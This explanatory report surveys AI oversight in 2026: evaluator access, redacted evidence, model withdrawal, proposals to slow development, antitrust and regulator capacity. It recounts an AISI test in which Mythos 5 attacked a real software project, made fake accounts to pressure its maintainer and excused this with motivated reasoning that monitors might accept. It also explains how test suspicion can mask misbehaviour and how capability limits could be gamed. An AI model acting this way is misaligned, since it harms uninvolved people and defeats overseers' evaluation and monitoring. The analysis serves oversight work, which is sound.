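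Anthropic has started something that looks similar. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets conditions for evaluators, including expertise and holding no shares in the company. The arrangement is a big improvement on reading a single document. But Anthropic chose its evaluator, agreed the terms and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a reactor's owner cannot end the NRC's oversight.

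Dependence on a company's goodwill can affect what evaluators write. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the design of the exercise, which let them exit silently, and had made it slower to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these may all have been fair decisions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh the relationship.

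However, legal rights do not guarantee good judgement. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Signs of the leak, including rust that kept clogging filters, had been building up for years while resident inspectors were on site. The NRC's own review concluded that the agency had failed to follow up on these signs.

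An inspector at an AI company would also have far more to read. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, they would take a person about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years. Anthropic used Claude for this, and an inspector would have to do something similar, preferably with another company's model.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

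Government evaluators can lose control of a model too. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

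AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents in ten of them had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

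In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour and has since tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. It has also given METR access to the transcripts so that an outside organisation can check its work.

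AISI then tried to find out why the model had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers replayed the run in a simulation with no internet connection. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so it relies on a written summary of its work so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

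After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued to attack in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have been badly misled about what it would do.

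The model often justified itself by writing that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave bad reasons for thinking so. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let it carry on. They call this motivated reasoning. It is a problem for anyone who relies on reasoning records, because a monitor may accept the excuse. Anthropic had reached a similar view about an earlier incident of its own, in which its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour.

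### Models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
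| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models looked much better than Mythos 5, but their outputs were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5's outputs did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

The difficulty is easy to see with some arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test of its behaviour, and *b* the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not. If it always behaves well when suspicious, evaluators will observe misbehaviour at the rate

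(1 − *a*) × *b*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, but it suspects one in 90% of evaluation runs and behaves well in those. Evaluators would see misbehavior in 0.1 × 10% = 1% of runs. They would see the same rate from a model that never suspects a test and really does misbehave in only 1% of runs.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought no real person was involved. AISI recommends that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. That seems wise, since Mythos 5 also described a real person as simulated.

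Finding no failures in testing would leave some doubt even if models never suspected they were being tested. By a standard statistical rule, if no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

Testing is still useful. AISI found a serious fault in Mythos 5, and it could examine the models' suspicions only because it had their full reasoning records. But the results are much stronger evidence when they indicate that a model is dangerous than when they indicate that it is safe.

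### The redacted evidence

When METR finished its work at Anthropic, the company let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top, as their agreement allowed, and describes the kinds of evidence missing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

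Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, raised the redactions with Burnham on 30 November and asked whether the developers would go along with his principles. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from his conversations with developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried by the pace of development. Byrne also asked Anthropic for the full report, and on 4 December it declined. He replied the same day (Byrne 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and complaining that companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

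Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, publishing a detailed account of how it does so would help every other developer go faster. But this is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and Byrne's committee is not a competitor. Anthropic had already trusted METR with the evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models and access limited to the researchers directly involved. A parliamentary committee could hardly match that, but it could let a few members read the report in a secure room, or ask AISI to read it and advise them.

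Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little means of enforcing this against a company whose records are in the United States. The public therefore has METR's conclusions but must trust METR that the hidden evidence supports them. METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes it more important for someone else to see it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

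Evaluators depend on employees willing to speak to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". They had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not give more specific reasons publicly.

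The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that what OpenAI has said about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

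Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A company that opens its records to evaluators needs rules about what staff may share, and somebody may have broken them. But even if the dismissals were justified, other employees now have reason to be guarded with evaluators, and will probably remain so until OpenAI explains what the three did wrong. To address this, a developer and its evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may share, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms.

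Whistleblower laws offer some protection, but they mostly cover reports to officials. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it identified. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who gave them the same information might have no protection under it.

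## Powers to withdraw, stop or slow AI development

An inspector who finds that a model is dangerous can do little unless somebody has the power to stop it. An operator might shut down a running system, such as a group of agents halfway through a task. A developer might withdraw a released model, so that customers lose access to it, or halt a training run. Governments, or developers acting together, might slow AI development as a whole.

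| Action | Who could order it | Legal basis | Speed | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a running system | The operator; a court | The operator's own authority; an injunction | Minutes for the operator; days or longer for a court | Yes, by restarting it |
| Withdraw a released model | The developer; the US Commerce Department; the European Commission | The developer's own authority; export controls; the AI Act | Hours in June 2026; probably much longer in Europe | Yes, if the developer runs the model on its own servers |
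| Halt a training run | The developer; a court | The developer's own authority; an injunction | Minutes for the developer; weeks or months for a court | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Slow the whole field | Legislatures; developers by agreement | A new statute; a contract, if competition law allows it | Months or years | Yes, but a lost lead may not return |

Developers can do the first three of these faster than anyone else. Outsiders' powers are patchy. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. No federal statute in the United States expressly lets an official halt a training run. A state attorney general could ask a judge to halt one, but would first have to know about it.

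Halting a training run is fairly easy to undo, because developers save copies of the model weights during training and can resume from the latest one. The main cost is idle chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 100,000 idle for two weeks costs about $67 million. A company that can afford such a cluster could absorb that cost, but it would worry more about what its competitors did in those two weeks.

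### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fullest example of a state withdrawing a model is the American government's action against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the two shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

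The government changed its mind within three days. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people had been given access to the model.

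Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something. The department often sends these to chipmakers about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

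- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

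Lutnick gave the risk of diversion to military intelligence as his reason, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

The company's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions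 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### Criticisms of the withdrawal

It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights. Under the department's long-standing advice on cloud computing, such remote access was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

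The public evidence of danger was also thin. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much less capable, and found that every one could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the administration complained that the company had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. But the government published no evidence that would let others determine who was right.

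In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and criteria. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that is-informed letters did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reports. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute made some people suspect that the administration had singled Anthropic out, and the order's secrecy did not reassure them.

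Of the five conditions, the government clearly met the ability to act, and it acted quickly. It did much worse on accountability, and outsiders cannot tell how good its judgment was. Export controls were also an odd tool because they restrict use by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, the Americans among them could have kept using the models, and its American staff could have kept using them internally in any case. Continued use by Americans might be tolerable if the fear is Chinese spying, but export controls would be useless against a model that its own developer could not control.

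Two days before the letter, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, had publicly argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's complaint was that the government should use such a power under a statute, with a fair and transparent process. Some European lawmakers were more worried that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI that their own countries relied on.

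### Models that nobody can recall

Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the eight models that could reproduce the exploit code. Lutnick could not have withdrawn it. He might have stopped American companies from hosting it, and a court might have ordered a website to delete the files, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could have kept running them without any contact with Moonshot.

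The remedy that ended the dispute would not have worked for open-weight models either. Anthropic's new classifier protects Fable 5 because it runs on Anthropic's servers, where users cannot remove it, but someone running an open-weight model at home can leave the classifier out. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same ability remained unrestricted. If they were, the order kept the ability from Anthropic's law-abiding customers but from few other people.

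Withdrawal is still useful. Most people use the most capable models through the developer's servers, so a government that can cut off access there can deal with the newest dangers first. But this power lasts only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, so it delays a danger more than it removes it.

### Proposals to slow the field

Withdrawing one company's model leaves its competitors free to continue, so many AI researchers want a way to slow every company. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

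Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem in terms of game theory. Suppose two developers each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race. If only one races, it values the outcome at 4 and the other values it at 0. Each does better by racing whether the other slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both cases, but only if somebody could detect the racing and impose the penalty.

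In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing AI development. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

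His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has; developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The political scientist David Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because serious government penalties back them up. He also doubts that an industry can be trusted to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

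Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), addresses part of this by calling for legislation. He wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as releases, under a defined process. He also proposes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would require a developer that finished a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

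How much a waiting period delays depends on how useful the new model is. Let *w* be the wait and *s* the speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one. During the wait, the developer can still work with the old model, so the time lost is

*w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*).

If a developer has to wait 60 days before using a new model that doubles the speed of its research, it loses 30 days. If the model made research ten times as fast, the developer would lose 54 days, and if it made research only 10% faster, fewer than six. The rule would therefore delay the developer very little while progress was ordinary and most when AI was speeding up its own development the most, which seems very attractive. But it would need inspectors inside the company, because nobody else could see which model the researchers were using.

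Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would, if continued, delay it by about two weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that researchers' day-to-day use of AI matters most, and that a much-publicised pause in training may barely slow them.

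Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to take that time without losing its lead over China. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the US lead.

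### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

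A limit needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

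perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of ½ would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers might agree, for example, not to go below 2 on some secret collection of text until they had proved their safeguards.

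The measure takes little computation, and it improves fairly smoothly as developers use more training compute, so reaching a limit would be less likely to surprise anyone. Developers would need to agree on how to divide up the text, which they could easily do by measuring per character. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with a perplexity of 4 and another into 50 with a perplexity of 16, their scores differ even though they have predicted the whole passage equally well, since 4¹⁰⁰ = 16⁵⁰.

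Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Kaplan is well placed to judge because he led the 2020 research showing how predictably text prediction improves with compute.

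The objection about reinforcement learning seems the most serious. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text, so a developer could keep to the limit and still build a far more dangerous agent. Worse, rewards can teach a model to fool its scorer, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do. A developer could also game the limit by making a model give deliberately vague predictions on the test text while keeping its full ability for other work.

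Perplexity also cannot measure how capable a model is relative to people, which Altman and Brockman want to limit. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even small models already beat people at this task, years before anyone thought them dangerous. Perplexity might still be useful alongside tests of what agents can do and how much they speed up research. Kaplan's readiness to publish figures is encouraging, because rivals must compare figures before they can agree on a limit.

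### The call for a prohibition

Some campaigners think no safeguard would be good enough. Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that nobody has a technical way to keep control of systems vastly more capable than people, and that a company that found one could not stop another from going ahead without it. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Countries that joined could use export controls and sanctions against anyone who tried to build it. He argues that this would be enforceable for now, because AI depends on a few chip companies and very visible data centres, but perhaps not for much longer.

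In 2025 Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

Unlike Altman and Brockman's limits, a ban would not require anyone to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. But an authority would have to recognise that a training run was going to produce superintelligence before the run finished, and there is no accepted test for that. It would probably have to forbid something easier to measure, such as very large training runs or AI research done mostly by AI, and accept that this would also block some harmless systems.

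### Trump's and Huang's objections

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within days. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he argued that slowing down would give China an advantage and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The remark about the president is a weak argument, since a president can stop only what he knows about and has the legal power to stop. The point about China, which critics also raise against licensing, is much stronger. If only American companies slowed down, companies beyond Washington's control might end up with the most powerful models. Amodei answers that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, especially if the US keeps advanced chips out of China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but wants Anthropic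 to go further. This may be right for a delay of a few months, but a delay of many years would require China's cooperation.

Trump's position may also be less fixed than it sounds. Amodei writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

According to Gioino, Huang thinks each company is responsible for safe deployment, and he does not call for a coordinated pause. Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies and would lose money in a slowdown. Each company can stop its own models faster than anyone else can, and OpenAI did pause some of its training after the July attack. But that pause came after the damage and did not bind other companies, and a careful company that stopped for longer would mostly lose its place to a less careful one.

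Investors also have reasons to resist a slowdown. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, so even a modest slowdown could hurt many people's savings.

### Competition law

Developers who want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreed pause looks a lot like one of these, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

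The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to condemn. The risk is greatest if all of them sign a contract to stop when any model fails a safety test. Felstead finds it easier to defend an arrangement in which each company separately hires the same auditor, who decides when to trigger a pause, though one company's failed test could still hold up another's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

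A safety motive may not be a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. A judge might treat a catastrophic risk differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

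On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On the public facts, the case looks weak. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither statement is a promise to cut output. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. The lawsuit could still make executives reluctant to discuss a slowdown.

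Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure the talks. Suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can legally agree to release fewer models could also use the opportunity to raise prices. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

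Guidance would offer only limited help, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could give safety work firmer protection, perhaps by copying the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, as an earlier Lawfare article suggested. The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds. Companies would need no waiver, because obeying a law is not conspiring, and the statute would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down.

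### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Congress has passed no such law, but on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

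An injunction would have the advantage of binding five of the leading developers at once, without any of them having to agree to anything with a competitor. But the nonprofits, unlike California's attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property, a requirement for private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law since 2004. That is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. A judge may also feel that elected politicians should make a decision of this size.

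In the two lawsuits, the nonprofits can use executives' warnings that AI is dangerous as evidence against the companies, and the subscribers can use executives' proposals to slow down together. The safest legal advice might be to say nothing on either subject, but this would be bad for everyone else.

If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to define "most advanced" and decide what evidence would justify lifting the order. Chinese developers and any American company outside the case could continue development.

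## Institutional capacity and accountability

If a judge ordered the leading developers to stop training, someone would have to check that they had stopped, and courts have no staff who could do it. An oversight body must have institutional capacity to do such work. It needs enough qualified staff, money for their pay and computing, access to models and records, and secure facilities for examining them. It also needs legal powers to demand what a company will not hand over, and it must work fast enough for its findings to be useful.

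A strict law controls very little if the office responsible for it lacks the capacity to enforce it. Suppose developers must submit each new model 30 days before release and may go ahead if the office does not object. If each examination takes ten people the full 30 days, an office with 20 examiners can examine only two models a month. When developers submit five in a month, they can lawfully release the other three unexamined.

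Voluntary promises have the same weakness. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Four oversight bodies

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 before its broad release. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In China, the Cyberspace Administration decides which AI services may launch.

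| Body | Staff | Money | Power to compel developers | Models examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million a year before the 2026 Budget | None | More than 30 by late 2025 |
| CAISSI, United States | Few, with an acting director | $10 million a year | None of its own; its parent department controls exports | No public total |
| AI Office, European Union | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | €46.5 million at its start | Can demand documents and access to models, restrict models and seek fines | No public total |
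| Cyberspace Administration, China | Not public for this work | Not public for this work | Can demand details of training data and algorithms, and keep a service off the market | 346 services accepted by March 2025 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The AI Office also funds research and promotes the use of AI, so only some of its staff work on frontier models. The Chinese figure counts services, most of them far from the frontier. China's AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, deals with foreign institutes like AISI, but it is a network of research bodies with no power over companies.

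The EU has more power over AI developers than Britain does, but fewer people to examine their systems. Its AI Office still needs staff who can read the material it demands, and a developer that wanted to obstruct the office could send it millions of transcripts.

CAISI has the least money of the three whose budgets are public, although most frontier developers are American. Its budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, ABC News reports. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, July 2026), and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make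 the centre harder for a president to abolish, but would not by itself give it power over developers.

### The British Budget

Burnham's government allocated another £500 million in the autumn 2026 Budget, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. But the Prime Minister's Office says the £500 million must pay for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, as well as for testing frontier AI.

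HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for AISI, £165 million for a biosecurity programme, and £60 million and £70 million for two cyber defence projects. If all four items are part of the £500 million, AISI's share is 24%. Spread evenly over three years, for example, the £120 million would raise the institute's annual funding from £66 million to £106 million, which is a large increase but much smaller than one would expect from the headline figure.

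### Other regulators and the developers' own spending

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 2,800 staff and a budget of roughly $950 million in 2025. It oversees 94 power reactors, as well as hospitals and other users of radioactive material. The Federal Aviation Administration's safety branch employs more than 7,000 people. An AI regulator would need far fewer, because there are only a few frontier developers and no fleet of aircraft to inspect. Even so, it is hard to see why the NRC's budget should be about 95 times CAISI's.

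The NRC also recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. Parliament or Congress could charge frontier developers similar fees, which would spare taxpayers and let the office grow with the industry. The legislature would need to set the fees by law so that companies could not threaten to withhold them.

Developers spend far more on computing than oversight bodies can. Renting a cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $200,000 an hour. CAISI's annual budget would pay for 50 hours, and AISI's for a little over two weeks. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, before the much larger clusters of the next two years. An oversight body does not have to match this spending, because examining a model takes far less computing than training it. But it cannot expect to repeat a developer's largest experiments, and will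 have to rely on the company's records for those.

### How many examiners

A rough estimate of the staff needed to examine every major model before release depends on these assumptions:

- Ten developers each release four major models a year, which makes 40.
- Each examination covers five subjects: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, attempts to escape human control, the strength of the safeguards, and the company's own procedures.
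- Four people work on each subject, so an examination takes 20 people.
- They need six weeks.
- Each examiner spends 24 weeks a year on examinations. The rest goes on leave, training and building new tests.

The number of examiners is then

40 × 20 × 6 ÷ 24 = 200.

The office needs 300 people, assuming one manager, lawyer, engineer or security specialist for every two examiners. AISI has perhaps half the technical staff required, and many of them do research rather than examinations.

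The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 20 models a year, ten people per examination and four weeks for each, the office would need about 33 examiners, or 50 staff in total. With 60 models, 30 people and 11 weeks (the time METR's small team spent at Anthropic), it would need 825 examiners, or about 1,240 staff in total.

Developers also tend to release models at about the same time. On average, fewer than five examinations would be under way, occupying 92 people, but if ten models arrived at once, all 200 examiners would have to stop all other work. A 30-day limit would raise the number of people needed for each examination from 20 to 28.

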